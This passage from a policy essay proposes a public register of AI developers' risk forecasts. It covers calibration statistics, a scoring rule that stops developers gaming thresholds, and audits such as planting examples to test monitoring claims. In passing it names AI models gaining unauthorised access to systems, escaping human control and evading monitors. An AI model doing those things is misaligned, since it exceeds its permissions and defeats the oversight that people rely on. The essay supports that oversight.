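None of these rules or proposals would give outsiders a record of how often things turn out worse than a developer predicted, but a register of forecasts could. Suppose a developer files 40 forecasts with an outside body at the start of each year, each with a threshold that it thinks the outcome has a 10% chance of exceeding. The forecasts might cover capabilities, such as the longest software task a model will complete by December; incidents, such as how many times its models will gain unauthorised access to a computer system; and safeguards, such as how many hidden gaps testers will find.

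The outcome is bad for the public if capabilities grow faster, or incidents happen more often, than the threshold. If the developer's probabilities are right, it should expect four breaches a year. Ten or more would be strong evidence that it was underestimating the probability of bad outcomes, because the chance of that many is only about 0.005 if its probabilities are right and the forecasts are independent.

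The test detects large errors more reliably than small ones. If bad cases happened 30% of the time, the developer would have ten or more breaches in about 80% of years. If they happened 20% of the time, twice as often as stated, it would have that many in only 27% of years. Pooling three years of forecasts raises the chance of detecting that smaller error to about 70%, with a similarly low risk of a false accusation.

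The weakest assumption is that the forecasts fail independently. One unexpected advance could breach every capability threshold at once. If the 40 forecasts fell into eight groups of five, and all five in a group always failed together, an honest developer would have ten or more breaches 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% if the forecasts were independent. The forecasts should therefore cover several years and largely unrelated subjects.

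The developer could also cheat by setting 36 thresholds so high that nothing could exceed them and four so low that anything would. It would then have four breaches every year and look perfectly calibrated. A proper scoring rule for thresholds prevents this. For a 1-in-10 bad case, the developer gets 0.9 penalty points for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the threshold, and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. With a threshold of six incidents, the penalty would be 0.3 points for three incidents and 3.6 for ten. A developer can expect the lowest penalty if it names the figure that it thinks has a 10% chance of being exceeded.

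Someone other than the developer should choose at least some of the questions, so that the developer can't avoid the awkward ones. The questions also need exact definitions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that countries and American states still disagree on key definitions in AI law. If one company counts every unauthorised login as an incident and another counts only those that cause damage, nobody can compare their records.

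The developer also influences the results. It can delay a model to avoid exceeding a capability threshold, which may be good for the public but makes its forecasting look better than it was. It can also stay under an incident threshold by not searching thoroughly for incidents. Random checks by outsiders, like the back-checks in Gujarat, might help with this second problem. Suppose a company missed or hid five incidents, each in a separate batch of records. If outsiders searched a random 20% of the batches and recognised any incident they came across, they would find at least one about 67% of the time.

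A register would work for forecasts of capabilities and ordinary incidents because they can be checked against results every year. It can't test a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk, because many years could pass without a catastrophe even if that estimate were far too low.

Forecasts of catastrophe have to be judged by audited evidence instead of a track record. An evaluator can't observe how often a model escapes human control, but can test the claims behind a low risk rating. For instance, if a developer says that its monitoring catches 95% of dangerous behaviour, the evaluator can plant 100 examples without warning and count how many the monitoring catches. If it catches only 80, the claim is almost certainly wrong, and readers should give the rating less weight. The developer could also register forecasts of these results.

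Evaluators still have to use judgement to turn the results of such tests into a probability of catastrophe. The planted examples may be easier to spot than the behaviour of a capable model trying to avoid detection, and different evaluators could reasonably reach different figures from the same results. This makes it especially important that developers don't choose their own evaluators.
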